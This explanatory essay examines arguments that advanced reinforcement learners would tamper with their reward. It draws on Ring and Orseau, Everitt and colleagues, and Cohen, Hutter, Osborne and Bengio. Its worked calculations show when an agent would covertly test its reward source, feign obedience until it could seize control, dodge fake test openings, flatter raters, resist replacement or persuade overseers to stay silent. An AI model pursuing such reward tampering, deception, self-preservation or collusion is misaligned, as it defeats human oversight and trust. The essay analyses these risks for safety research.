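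A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate how sure it has to be that the box exists before it does this. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Ignoring it is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1 - p)$, which assumes that the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

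$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 has to be about 91 per cent sure. The real thresholds would usually be lower, because the calculation assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that, if there is no box, an agent that doesn't try to use one gets the maximum reward.

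Ring and Orseau also considered three other agents, supporting their conclusions with informal arguments and some proofs. A goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations match a goal, and it uses the box to display those observations if this is quicker than bringing them about without it. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it has the box show something perfectly predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that teach it about its environment, avoids relying on the box, because it can't learn much about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself.

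Ring and Orseau's result for the goal-seeking agent depends on their defining its goal entirely in terms of observations. A convincing display therefore achieves the goal. An agent whose goal referred to the world outside the box would gain nothing from a false display, though it is much harder to say how an engineer would give it such a goal.

Unlike the rats, these agents include one whose thinking stays intact. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner's use of the box to human drug use, but note that the agent can still reason and receive information. It needs to falsify only its reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like human addicts because they have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the world. The worry that an agent will defend its supply of reward therefore applies most to the reinforcement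 learner, which can still see people approaching.

### Begging and flattery

Gaming and tampering are often hard to tell apart from an agent's behavior alone. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function when it breaks a condition that the user was relying on to make the reward match the task. In the grid, one such condition was that the agent would pass the user. An agent that dodges the user and then pushes rocks to the goal area has therefore tampered, but if the world had no user and no number squares, an agent pushing the same rocks would be following a badly written reward function. To tell the difference, an observer would need to know which part of the world serves as the reward function and what the designers assumed about it.

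A dog that begs at the table raises the same difficulty. If its owner enjoys the begging and gives it a treat, begging is just another trick, and nothing has gone wrong. If the owner has resolved to give treats only for sitting but gives in after ten minutes of whining, the dog has got a treat that the rule didn't allow. If the owner gives in every night until the rule is effectively "treats for whining", the dog has changed the rule itself. This looks a lot like feedback tampering, even though the owner handed over every treat. Checking whether the trainer still hands out the treats is therefore a useful first test, but it isn't sufficient, because the dog may have influenced the trainer.

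Even the Paris dog is not a clear-cut case. If the rule was "steak for bringing a child out of the water", the dog gamed the rule while satisfying it. But the people on the bank presumably meant to reward rescuing children who had fallen in by accident, and they took a wet child as a sign of an accident. If so, the dog falsified the evidence, which is input tampering.

Everitt and colleagues give social media algorithms as a possible existing example of tampering. Some people suspect that these algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If they do, and if their task is to serve useful content, Everitt and colleagues would count this as tampering. That seems right if the algorithm changes what people are disposed to like. If it only finds posts that people already like but that do them no good, it is gaming its criterion rather than tampering.

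An assistant trained on people's ratings could flatter its rater. It might add a compliment to a correct answer, and the rater might give it an extra point because compliments are pleasant. This is gaming, and the developers can tell raters to ignore compliments. The assistant might instead praise the rater's mistaken theory so persuasively that the rater believes the theory has been confirmed. This is closer to input tampering, because the rater now has false information about the answer. Telling raters to mark down wrong answers won't help, because they think the answer is right. If the developers then train a reward function on those ratings, the mistake will affect how it scores later answers.

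The assistant doesn't need a plan to do any of this. Training could reinforce flattery because it got higher ratings, just as brain stimulation could reinforce bar-pressing in a rat that didn't know there was a wire in its head. We would need experiments to find out whether a language model ever flatters in order to get reward. Either way, the flattery does the same harm to the rater, who now believes the mistaken theory, but the motive matters for predicting what the assistant would do if it found a way to enter the ratings itself.

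## What a reward signal leaves open

Ring and Orseau's calculation takes as given the probability that an agent assigns to the existence of a delusion box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that their arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. A reader might also ask why an agent that has only received honest rewards would suspect there was anything to exploit. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that honest rewards leave the agent unsure what earns them, and that a capable agent would try to find out.

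If people send an agent a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, the agent has to work out what that something is. It may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and according to the paper's abstract, "no observation can refute that".

A dog in training faces the same ambiguity. The trainer says "sit", the dog sits, and the trainer looks pleased, reaches into a bag and takes out a treat. The trainer thinks of the treat as a reward for sitting, but as far as the dog can tell, a treat may be what happens when something reaches into the bag.

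### The magic box

In the paper's main thought experiment, a magic box perfectly measures how good the world is, which nobody can actually do, and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. The natural plan, as Cohen described it to Hear This Idea, is to show this number to a reinforcement learner, let it learn how its actions change the number, and have it choose actions that raise it.

To get the number from the box to the agent, someone points a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits and sends them to the agent's computer as its reward. A designer who cared about economic data could send figures over the internet instead. Cohen thought this made no real difference, because a physical system would still carry the number.

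One of the hosts asked why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that the agent's program works with actions and observations, and that nobody has a clear way to turn a sentence into a program that chooses actions to carry it out, though he didn't say this was impossible. Language models do act on written instructions, but developers train them to do this partly with reward, which again raises the question of what they learned from the reward.

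Since the box is always right, a bad outcome can't be due to a badly chosen criterion. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for the failure he has in mind because it suggests that specifying the goal more carefully would have prevented the problem. But even a trainer with a perfect definition of "sit" has to get the treat from the bag to the dog.

### Two models that fit every past reward

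Once the agent has a long record of actions and rewards, it needs a theory of where the rewards come from. One hypothesis, the distal model, is that reward depends on the state of the world the trainer cares about, here the number on the box. Another, the proximal model, is that reward depends on the signal that reaches the agent, whatever caused it, here the number the camera records. Cohen took the names from the problem of distal content, the philosophical puzzle of why a perception of a tree is about the tree and not the light that reaches the eye.

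Write $b_t$ for the number on the box at step $t$, $c_t$ for the number that the camera sees and $r_t$ for the reward. The two models are

$$\text{distal: } r_t = b_t \qquad\qquad \text{proximal: } r_t = c_t.$$

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, $b_t$ and $c_t$ have been equal at every step, so both models fit the whole record. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this on the agent's beliefs:

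$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{distal} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{proximal})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{distal})}.$$

The last fraction is 1 because both models predicted the record equally well. An agent that starts out thinking the distal model is nine times as likely as the proximal one will still think so after a million honest rewards.

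For the dog, the distal model is "treats come from doing what the trainer wants" and the proximal model is "treats come from the bag, whoever opens it". The two models predict different outcomes only in situations that a normal training session never includes.

| Situation | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Box shows 0.7, camera has a clear view | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Box shows 0.4, camera has a clear view | 0.4 | 0.4 |
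| Box shows 0.4, camera sees a sheet of paper marked 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Dog sits, trainer opens the bag | Treat | Treat |
| Dog wanders off, bag stays shut | No treat | No treat |
| Dog wanders off and noses the bag open | No treat | Treat |

Asked in the interview which model is true, Cohen said that both are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the flow of information. So an agent that considers the proximal model has noticed something true about how its reward reaches it, rather than misunderstood its training.

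### The sheet of paper

The agent can settle the question by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. As Cohen and Hutter describe in their article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent then sees the number on the paper and remembers getting that number as its reward, so its past rewards no longer all match the number on the box.

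One such test can change the agent's beliefs a great deal. Suppose the agent that thinks the distal model nine times as likely also allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that a fault would produce a reward of 0.9 while the box shows 0.4. If it then receives a reward of 0.9, the odds in favour of the proximal model rise by a factor of a thousand, from 1:9 to about 111:1. The agent's confidence in that model rises from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent.

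No test could do the same for the distal model. Every number the agent receives comes through the last link in the chain, so a theory about that link always fits. The camera is not the last link, and an agent could also test whether reward follows the camera or the wire behind it. Such tests can only move the agent's theory closer to its own computer. An experiment can therefore give a clear answer even though "no observation can refute" the proximal hypothesis.

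The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a human smile, and so tries gluing a printed photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

A person who did this would probably conclude that she had fooled the camera and had learned nothing from the trick about what the designers wanted. The agent could reach the same conclusion, but in the paper's set-up that wouldn't change what it does, because it picks actions by the reward it expects, and the photograph brings reward. Similarly, a dog that has got its nose into the treat bag may understand that its trainer will be annoyed, but if it cares only about treats, the annoyance matters to it only if it affects the supply.

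The dog may not need to plan an experiment, because trainers drop treats. A dog that eats one off the floor without having sat has already seen the distal model fail. A real agent could also get some of its evidence from accidents, such as a lens getting dirty or a person walking in front of a camera.

### Asking where reward comes from

Whether an advanced agent would run the test depends on four premises. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works, including how it produces reward, at least as well as people do. Cohen called this the paper's key insight when he spoke to the University of Oxford. If people can think of several ways reward might depend on actions, we should expect a very advanced agent to think of them too.

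The idea that success requires such hypotheses appeared earlier in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which notes that an agent can succeed only by learning what it needs to do to get reward.

Cohen's best argument for the premise is about an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what might score points and testing those guesses, then use what it has learned in the remaining rounds. It can bring knowledge from earlier games, such as the fact that a shiny yellow disc is probably a coin, but sometimes it will still have to experiment. An agent that never considered where its score came from would waste most of its 50 rounds. Similarly, a program that talks to depressed patients could hardly outdo a human therapist unless it could come up with explanations of what was wrong with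 each patient.

This is convincing for agents that must learn new tasks as they go. It is much less convincing for an agent with one fixed job, and Cohen agreed that training could produce a good policy for some narrow tasks without any explicit reasoning about what the task is. An agent can also learn to interfere with a camera without a theory about it. In a small grid world in *MONA* (2025), an agent gets a reward for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends as soon as a camera detects a box going in. The agent can score more by first blocking the camera's view with a box. An agent that practised in this grid for long enough could find the trick by chance, much as a habit-driven dog could eventually stumble into the cupboard. The premise matters for tampering that an agent has never practised.

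Today's systems sometimes fail to form the right hypotheses. Suppose a video-game agent is rewarded for reaching a star that has always been at the right-hand edge of the screen. When the designers move the star to the left, the agent may still run to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. As with the magic box, two hypotheses fit every past reward equally well, in this case "reach the star" and "go right". Cohen thought a competent agent would try the more plausible option, see what reward it got and adjust. He acknowledged that in some of these experiments the agent receives no reward after training, so it has no way to find out which hypothesis is right. But he expected that an agent would be limited in what it could do if it became convinced of one hypothesis when the evidence supported two.

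That expectation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the logic alone. A system can excel at thousands of tasks and still have one fixed idea that its training never tested.

### What a test is worth

According to the second premise, an advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the value of information and to act on that understanding. It will run a test when it expects the benefit of knowing the result to outweigh what it gives up to run the test.

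The Conversation traces the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to divide patients between two untested treatments to cure the most people. A doctor who gives everyone the treatment that looks better so far may never learn that the other works better, but one who keeps experimenting needlessly gives some patients the worse treatment. How much to experiment depends on how uncertain the doctor is and how many patients are still to come.

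The same considerations apply to the sheet of paper. Suppose obedience earns an agent 0.7 per step, control of the camera would earn 1.0, and 1,000 steps remain. Without a test, the agent expects to earn $0.7 \times 1{,}000 = 700$. The test takes one step, during which we assume that the agent earns nothing. If the distal model is right, the agent goes back to obedience for the other 999 steps. If the proximal model is right, it takes control of the camera and gains 0.3 on each of them. With $p$ for the probability it gives to the proximal model, the expected gain from testing is

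$$0.3 \times 999 \times p - 0.7.$$

At $p = 0.1$ this comes to about 30, or 29.3 after accounting for the test itself. The agent therefore has good reason to test the proximal model even though it thinks the model is probably wrong. Testing is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above about 0.0023, or one in 430.

At a probability of one in a billion, the expected benefit is 0.0000003, which is negligible next to the loss of 0.7. In the interview, Cohen gave a similar example of an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about the next five rewards. That agent shouldn't bother to test them.

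The number of remaining steps matters as much as the probability. The table gives the expected gain after subtracting the cost of the test.

| Probability of the proximal model | 20 steps remain | 1,000 steps remain | 100,000 steps remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 149.2 | 14,999.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 29.3 | 2,999.3 |
| 0.01 | −0.6 | 2.3 | 299.3 |
| 0.001 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 29.3 |
| One in a billion | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

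Even at one in a billion, the test would become worthwhile for an agent with about 2.3 billion steps left. A program that makes ten decisions a second gets through that many in a little over seven years.

These figures assume that an agent that learns the proximal model is right can then take control at once and keep it, which the paper's fifth and sixth premises address. They also assume that the agent makes this calculation. A timid dog may never go near the bag, whatever it stands to gain. Cohen takes this possibility seriously because he has designed, on paper, an agent too pessimistic to run such tests. When a host asked whether the second premise was needed, since it seemed to follow from the agent's being advanced, Cohen cited his design as a counterexample. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the premise unless someone makes a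 special effort to avoid it.

### The chess player

Past rewards don't favour either model, so the probability $p$ depends on what the agent was inclined to believe at the start. The third premise is that an advanced agent is unlikely to have an overwhelming initial bias towards the distal model. The agent doesn't have to think the proximal model is as likely as the distal one, because a probability of one in a hundred can be enough, as the table shows.

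Cohen's own example of an agent that violates this premise is a chess program that has never observed anything except chess positions. Its distal model is "I get reward when I win at chess". To state the proximal model, it would have to suppose that there is a planet Earth, that a computer there is simulating a chess game, and that reward arrives when this computer records a win. The proximal model is far more complicated, and nothing in the program's experience calls for the extra parts, so a rational program would spend no time on it.

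Even if the program did think of the theory, it would have trouble testing it. Its only actions are chess moves, so it would have to find a sequence of pawn moves that somehow got someone watching the game to interfere with the computer.

A program that does a company's accounts, by contrast, may need to understand computers, cameras and the people who operate them to do its work. Once it has a detailed model of all this, it takes very little extra to state the theory that reward comes from a particular camera. In a later essay on the chance of an AI catastrophe, Cohen adds that designers will probably give many advanced agents a ready-made model of the world, much as they now build on models that others have already trained. He accepts that people can get useful results from agents in small artificial worlds, such as programs that search for faster ways to multiply matrices. But he thinks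 this will become less attractive as agents get better than people at choosing which small problems are worth solving.

A dog lives in the same kitchen as the treat bag and already knows about hands, doors and food. "Treats come from the bag" may well be a simpler theory for a dog than "treats come from doing what the trainer wants", because the second requires some idea of what a trainer wants.

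Cohen also compares a strong bias against the proximal model to dogmatism, arguing that an agent that dismisses one reasonable hypothesis without evidence will probably dismiss others and become less capable. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent that ignored only the proximal model would do its intended task just as well as before. It would lose only the extra reward from tampering, which nobody wanted it to have. The real difficulty is that nobody knows how to make an agent ignore that one model while still considering other reasonable hypotheses.

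The bias would also have to favour the right hypothesis. Cohen imagined a chatbot that firmly believes its aim is to hear users say "perfect, that's great". It never wonders about wires or memory cells, so in one sense it has a strong bias. But it still has to hear the words through a microphone, and it may well consider the possibility that what the microphone picks up is what counts.

### Marking some rewards as false

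A host of Hear This Idea suggested that, as a remedy, the designers could put a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. The agent would then have examples in which the camera's number was not the real reward.

Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to tell the agent this. Suppose they press a button whenever a reward is false, and the agent's program disregards the reward on those steps. The distal model stays the same. The proximal model becomes "reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody is pressing the button". Both models still fit the whole record, because the proximal model can predict anything for the steps when the button is pressed, with no reward to contradict it.

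A dog trainer would face the same problem. Suppose she sometimes lets the dog nose open the treat bag, then says "no" and takes the treat away before the dog can eat it. The dog may learn that only sitting earns treats, or it may learn that the bag supplies treats unless somebody says "no". In the second case, it has good reason to try the bag when nobody is home.

The designers could also supply the correct reward on those steps, for instance by typing in the number on the box while the paper covers the camera. That would refute the theory that reward equals what the camera sees. But it would still be consistent with the theory that reward is whatever arrives at the computer, because the typed number has to arrive there too.

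Cohen said he would be interested to see people investigate this proposal. Each exception makes the proximal model a little more complicated, and he thought that enough exceptions might make it so complicated that the agent never considers it.

A rough calculation shows how much complication would be enough. Suppose the agent halves its initial confidence in a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to state it, and would otherwise consider the two models equally likely. In the example with 1,000 steps, the test stops being worthwhile once the proximal model takes nine more bits to state than the distal one, since nine halvings bring the odds down to 1 in 512. With a million steps remaining, the difference has to be nineteen bits. Both numbers are encouragingly small, but the designers would need to know how the agent represents its hypotheses, and for a large neural network they generally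 don't. A clever agent may also find a shorter way to state the same hypothesis, such as replacing a dozen separate exceptions for a dozen false rewards with the single clause "unless the button is down".

### The price of a test

The fourth premise is that the agent could test between the two models while giving up little, whichever turned out to be true. Cohen thought this very likely because a brilliant agent can usually come up with such a test. In his essay, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees, since they would have to claim that no such test exists among the enormous range of things the agent could do.

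Under both the proximal and the distal model, the agent loses little by running the paper test except the time it could have spent on its work. If it writes a 1 on the sheet, the proximal model predicts the maximum reward during the test, and the distal model predicts that covering the camera will not change the reward.

The main drawback of testing is the risk of getting caught. Suppose the designers of the earlier agent, which has 1,000 steps left and a probability of 0.1, will switch it off for good if they notice the test. Testing is worth 729.3 in total if they don't notice, and obedience is worth 700, so a 4 per cent chance of detection is enough to cancel the advantage. A dog that noses the bag in front of its trainer may similarly lose the rest of the session.

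This makes crude tests unattractive to a cautious agent, but subtle ones remain possible. The experiment works with any difference, however small, between the number on the box and the number at the camera. A smear on the lens that turns a 0.70 into a 0.76 or a 0.10 would be enough. The lower reading would look like an accidental fault, because people don't expect an agent to sabotage its own reward. A dog can also avoid notice by waiting until its trainer goes to answer the door.

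An agent can't test which model is right if its designers stop showing it its reward after training. Cohen has acknowledged that the paper should have had a separate premise saying that a test is possible, though he argues that the fourth premise covers this case, since a test that doesn't exist can be treated as infinitely expensive. The agent would still not be safe by default. If it remained unsure, it would try to satisfy both models, so it would put effort into improving the world and also into keeping a 1 in front of the camera.

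### What Cohen's readers objected to

In the essay, Cohen estimated how likely the premises were to fail, deliberately overstating his doubts. His estimates apply to very advanced agents whose owners don't try to avoid the premises. He gave the first premise a 10 per cent chance of failing for at least 5 per cent of such agents, the second a 40 per cent chance of failing for at least 40 per cent, the third a 25 per cent chance of failing for at least 35 per cent, and the fourth a 30 per cent chance of failing for at least 30 per cent. These are one person's guesses, but they show that he considered the first premise much the safest.

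One commenter on the essay accepted the premise that an advanced agent would come up with good hypotheses about reward, but denied that this determined what the agent would pursue. The commenter gave the example of a monk who can easily work out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation. The monk may decline them for that very reason, because he knows they would change what he cares about.

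Cohen conceded that he had worded the premise badly, and said he had meant it to imply that the agent deliberately models where its reward comes from. He also argued that an agent that uses the rewards it observes to refine its idea of success, and then pursues success, will run the test whatever its ultimate reason for wanting to succeed. That is a good answer for an agent that keeps treating reward as evidence of success, but the monk has stopped doing so. The magic box example can't settle whether training with reward tends to produce monks.

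The same reader noted that even an agent with no interest in reward might want to control the reward process, to stop its trainers from using reward to change its goals. A dog that wanted to keep its current habits might hide the treat bag for the same reason. If the reader is right, parts of Cohen's conclusion could be true even where his premises are false.

Others objected to how he had presented the argument. Cohen had told readers that the argument deserved their time partly because professional computer scientists had certified it as valid in peer review. One commenter replied that reviewers mostly filter out papers that are badly written or uninteresting, and that published papers often contain uncorrected mistakes. Cohen answered that reviewers do try to check validity, even if they sometimes fail. The commenter has the stronger case, at least on the four premises. A reviewer can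 check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but these premises are predictions about machines that didn't exist when the paper came out.

The reader who brought up the monk understood how the argument leads to an agent that interferes with its reward, but not how the six premises lead to catastrophe. The first four premises lead only to an agent that has put a sheet of paper in front of a camera and learned that its reward depends on the paper.

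## Why behaviour changes when the agent can overpower the trainer

An agent that has learned that its reward depends on the number a camera reads may go on working as before while people can switch it off, because doing its job is then the safest way to keep a high number in front of the camera. Its behaviour changes only when it becomes strong enough to take control of the reward process and keep that control.

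*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a bear cub whose trainer teaches it to behave by giving it fish. The cub grows into a grizzly, realises how strong it is, and takes the fish out of the trainer's hands. This example is better than the one Cohen gave to MPs, which compared two species, so a listener could attribute the difference in behaviour to temperament. Here the same animal wants fish throughout, but its best policy changes from performing to grabbing the fish once it is an adult.

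### When an attempt at control pays

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.8 per step by obeying. An attempt to take control of the reward process lasts 100 steps, during which the agent earns nothing. If the attempt succeeds, the agent earns 1.0 on every later step. If it fails, people switch the agent off and it earns nothing more.

With $n$ steps remaining and a probability $q$ of success, obedience is worth $0.8n$ and the attempt is worth $q(n - 100)$. The attempt is worth more when $q$ is above 0.8 and

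$$n > \frac{100q}{q - 0.8}.$$

If the attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, obedience has the higher expected reward however many steps remain, because half of 1.0 is less than 0.8. If the chance is 95 per cent, the attempt has the higher expected reward when more than about 633 steps remain.

| Steps remaining | Obedience | Attempt, 50% chance | Attempt, 85% chance | Attempt, 95% chance |
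|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 100 | 170 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 765 | 855 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,950 | 8,415 | 9,405 |

Every agent in the table has the same goal, to maximise its total reward. They differ only in how capable they are and how far ahead they look. The change in behaviour can be abrupt. With 10,000 steps left, an agent with an 80 per cent chance of taking over successfully does its job, while one with an 81 per cent chance tries to take over.

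A capable agent with a short horizon still obeys. With 300 steps left, even a takeover certain to succeed would yield only 200, while obedience would yield 240. Cohen accepted in his interview with Hear This Idea that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't try to take over, which is why short horizons are one of the proposed remedies. Everitt and colleagues built a grid world with a similar trade-off between delay and later reward, but tampering there could not fail.

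One of the interview's hosts thought that an agent would find it much easier to hack its own code than to take over the world. Cohen replied that setting a memory cell to its maximum does the agent little good if people notice and shut it down the next day. An agent that gets a reward of 1.0 per step for 50 steps receives 50 in total, but it could have received 800 by obeying for 1,000 steps. For the same reason, he doubted that somewhat weaker agents would cause smaller catastrophes. But this assumes that people notice. A smear on the lens that raised every reading by 0.05 would increase the agent's reward from the first day without a takeover, so Cohen's all-or-nothing picture is probably too simple.

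The other host asked how much of the argument depends on the agent's theory of reward, and how much on its worry that somebody will interfere. Cohen thought the agent has to take the proximal model seriously and also needs a workable plan for gaining control of the camera. If it were convinced that its reward tracked a certain person's satisfaction, it might expect a takeover to lower the reward, because that person might object.

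Suppose a takeover benefits the agent only if the proximal model is right. With 10,000 steps left and a 95 per cent chance of success, the agent has to be more than 85 per cent sure of that model before it attempts one. The agent that tried the sheet of paper went from 10 per cent sure to about 99 per cent sure, so a small, harmless-looking test could lead an obedient agent to attempt a takeover.

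People could also raise the reward for obedience. At 0.98 per step, an agent with a 95 per cent chance of success would never try to take over. But an agent that gets 0.98 for mediocre work has little to gain by doing the work well, so the reward becomes much less useful for training. Bengio and colleagues also expect a deal between people and a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI can take over. In the example, an agent with a 99 per cent chance of success rejects even 0.98 per step if more than 9,900 steps remain.

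An agent also has less reason to obey if it expects the rewards for obedience to end. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that knows a new version will replace it may act urgently, even if it isn't sure its plan will work. Suppose the agent counts rewards over the next 10,000 steps, but its developers will replace it after 1,000. The replacement reduces the value of obedience to 800 without making the agent any more capable. An attempt to overpower the trainer that would also prevent the replacement is worth $9{,}900q$, which is more than 800 if the chance of success, $q$, is above about 8 per cent.

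### Whether any route to control exists

So far we have assumed the agent's chance of success. The last two of the six premises in Cohen and colleagues' argument concern that chance.

The fifth assumption is that an achievement is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions if nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules it out. Taking control of the world's strategically important infrastructure is one such achievement. Cohen adds that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find a way to do it.

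An agent can have a rich set of actions without having a body. Bengio and colleagues contrast an agent with a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. An AI on an isolated computer can at least talk to its operators. One with internet access can do far more, since the head of an organisation could now work entirely remotely. Until robots improve, such an AI would still depend on people for electricity and hardware, but it could pay them, persuade them or hack their systems.

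The premise's step from "nothing rules it out" to "it is probably possible" is rather quick. Nobody has proved that White can't force a win at chess, yet most strong players believe that perfect play leads to a draw. Cohen's wording is stricter, since it requires that nobody could conceivably find a proof of impossibility, but it is hard to see how anyone would show that for taking over the world.

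The more obvious objection is that large and capable groups have tried to take over the world and failed. When a host raised this, Cohen agreed that it is very hard. Conquerors who got part of the way relied on soldiers and officials who could desert them, and the conquerors eventually died.

An agent with a long horizon has to keep control as well as win it. If people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of regaining control and switching the agent off at each step after a successful takeover, the agent can expect at most about 1,000 further steps of reward, however long its horizon. With 10,000 steps left and a 95 per cent chance of initial success, attempting a takeover has an expected reward of about 950, far less than the 8,000 from obedience. The attempt has a higher expected reward than obedience only if the chance of losing control is below about one in 30,000 per step.

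A defender of the premise could answer that the failed conquerors were people fighting other people. Osborne told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that advanced AI could pose as much risk to people as people have posed to other species, such as the dodo. Bengio and colleagues note that large differences in power between human groups have generally ended badly for the weaker side. An AI could also copy itself and wouldn't age. These are good reasons not to take much comfort from history, but they don't establish that an AI would have a route to lasting control. Unlike the dodo, people can also foresee the danger and choose not to build such an AI.

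Cohen gave a 15 per cent chance that this premise fails for at least a tenth of very advanced agents. That estimate seems too confident, given how little anyone knows about what a takeover would involve.

### Whether the more capable side would win

The sixth premise is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible. Here the game is the contest between the agent and people over the reward process.

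Cohen told the MPs that the only part that is hard to grasp is that AI could be as good at outfoxing people in geopolitics as it is at simple games. He said nobody would be happy if their life depended on beating an AI at chess. His co-author Osborne had given the best objection to this comparison earlier in the hearing. Games suit AI unusually well because the rules are explicit, records of past games are plentiful and the whole board is usually visible. Real work is much messier, so Osborne warned against reading too much into AI's success at games. Cohen answered that AI was becoming more general and could already grasp the rules of much more complex domains.

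Chess is also misleading because both sides start with the same pieces. In a contest with an AI, people would start with the power stations, the armies and the off switch. Even a grandmaster can lose to a good club player if she starts without a queen. And in some games, skill hardly matters. Even the cleverest player can't expect to do better than break even at rock, paper, scissors against someone who chooses at random.

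The phrases "sufficiently advanced" and "if winning is possible" protect the premise from most of these objections. If an agent lost a contest it could have won, that would suggest it wasn't advanced enough. Cohen more or less accepts this, treating the premise as the claim that an AI capable of taking over is a coherent idea. He gave only a 5 per cent chance that the premise fails for even one in a hundred very advanced agents. His confidence is reasonable on that reading, but the premise then doesn't settle whether or when anyone will build such an agent.

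In an article that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". The six premises support only the claim that an agent could take control and would gain by doing so. Concluding that humans would go extinct also requires a reason why keeping control would use up resources that people need to live.

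### Testing an agent that can wait

An agent doesn't have to choose once and for all between obeying and attacking. Suppose it has 10,000 steps left and a 50 per cent chance of taking control now, but expects that chance to rise to 95 per cent in 1,000 steps. Attacking now is worth 4,950, and obeying to the end is worth 8,000. Obeying for 1,000 steps and then attacking is worth

$$0.8 \times 1{,}000 + 0.95 \times 8{,}900 = 9{,}255.$$

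For the first 1,000 steps, an agent following the best policy behaves exactly like an obedient one. Even an agent that already had a 95 per cent chance of overpowering the trainer would do better to wait if it expected that chance to reach 99 per cent by the end of those steps, because waiting would be worth 9,611 and attacking now would be worth 9,405.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the possibility of tampering in the future therefore gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people now. It might do its job in the meantime only to avoid suspicion. In the example, the possibility of tampering does not add much to the incentive for self-preservation. An agent that meant to obey to the end would lose 8,000 if people switched it off at the start, and the waiting agent would lose 9,255. The more important difference is the incentive to deceive, because an agent that will always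 obey has no plan to hide, whereas the waiting agent could lose everything if people discovered its plan.

Stephen Metcalfe asked Cohen at the hearing whether people couldn't simply pull the plug. "Today, absolutely", Cohen replied, and said there wouldn't even be a need to. He was worried about a system much smarter than people, which could hide its intentions until pulling the plug no longer worked. Metcalfe thought this scenario unrealistic and asked instead about repeatability, whether a system reliably does what its users want. Cohen agreed that this was worth checking in some settings, but not as protection against a catastrophe. If an agent has good reason to pass a test, repeating the test reveals little about what the agent will do when that reason is gone.

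A more informative test changes what the agent believes it can gain. Bengio and colleagues suggest developers could make an AI believe they were about to replace it and watch whether it tried to escape, provided they did this extremely carefully and in an isolated environment. A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, as with a cupboard left open on purpose. Suppose an agent with 10,000 steps left sees an opening that would give it a 95 per cent chance of success, but suspects the opening is fake and that trying to use it will get it switched off. It will leave the opening alone if it thinks the chance of a trick is more than about 15 per cent.

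Fake openings could therefore deter an agent better than they expose it. If developers set them often enough, and the agent can't tell them from real ones, it has good reason to ignore both. The deterrence ends once the agent learns to tell them apart, which an agent that plans better than its testers might well do.

The case against testing also assumes that the agent judges its chances correctly. An agent that believes it has a 95 per cent chance of success, when the true figure is 30 per cent, will make the attempt and probably fail, quite possibly where people can see it. Bengio and colleagues think that dangerous abilities may improve steadily, with no single point at which AI becomes dangerous. If so, clumsy attempts are likely to come before successful ones, and studying weaker agents would give people some warning. Much would then depend on how developers respond, because Bengio and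 colleagues also warn that detecting deception without removing its causes may select for AIs that hide it better.

### Agents that watch one another

Cohen told Hear This Idea that he expects AI systems more capable than people to fail at overseeing a very advanced agent. If the overseers are also long-term planners trained with reward, the same premises apply to them, and they would take control of their own reward if they could. The advanced agent only has to offer to run a program that creates a helper, which will take over the world and secure maximum reward for all of them forever. The overseers only have to not raise the alarm, and don't need to help or even negotiate. Cohen saw no reason for them to refuse, and thought that more layers of overseers would not help.

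One reason for an overseer to refuse is that the advanced agent may not keep its promise. Suppose an overseer earns 0.8 per step for watching and expects the plot to succeed with a probability of 95 per cent. Over a long horizon, it gains by staying silent only if it is more than about 84 per cent sure that it will get its share if the plot succeeds. Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, argue that deals hold only while neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. After a takeover, the advanced agent would no longer need the overseers, so this argument gives an overseer reason to doubt the promise.

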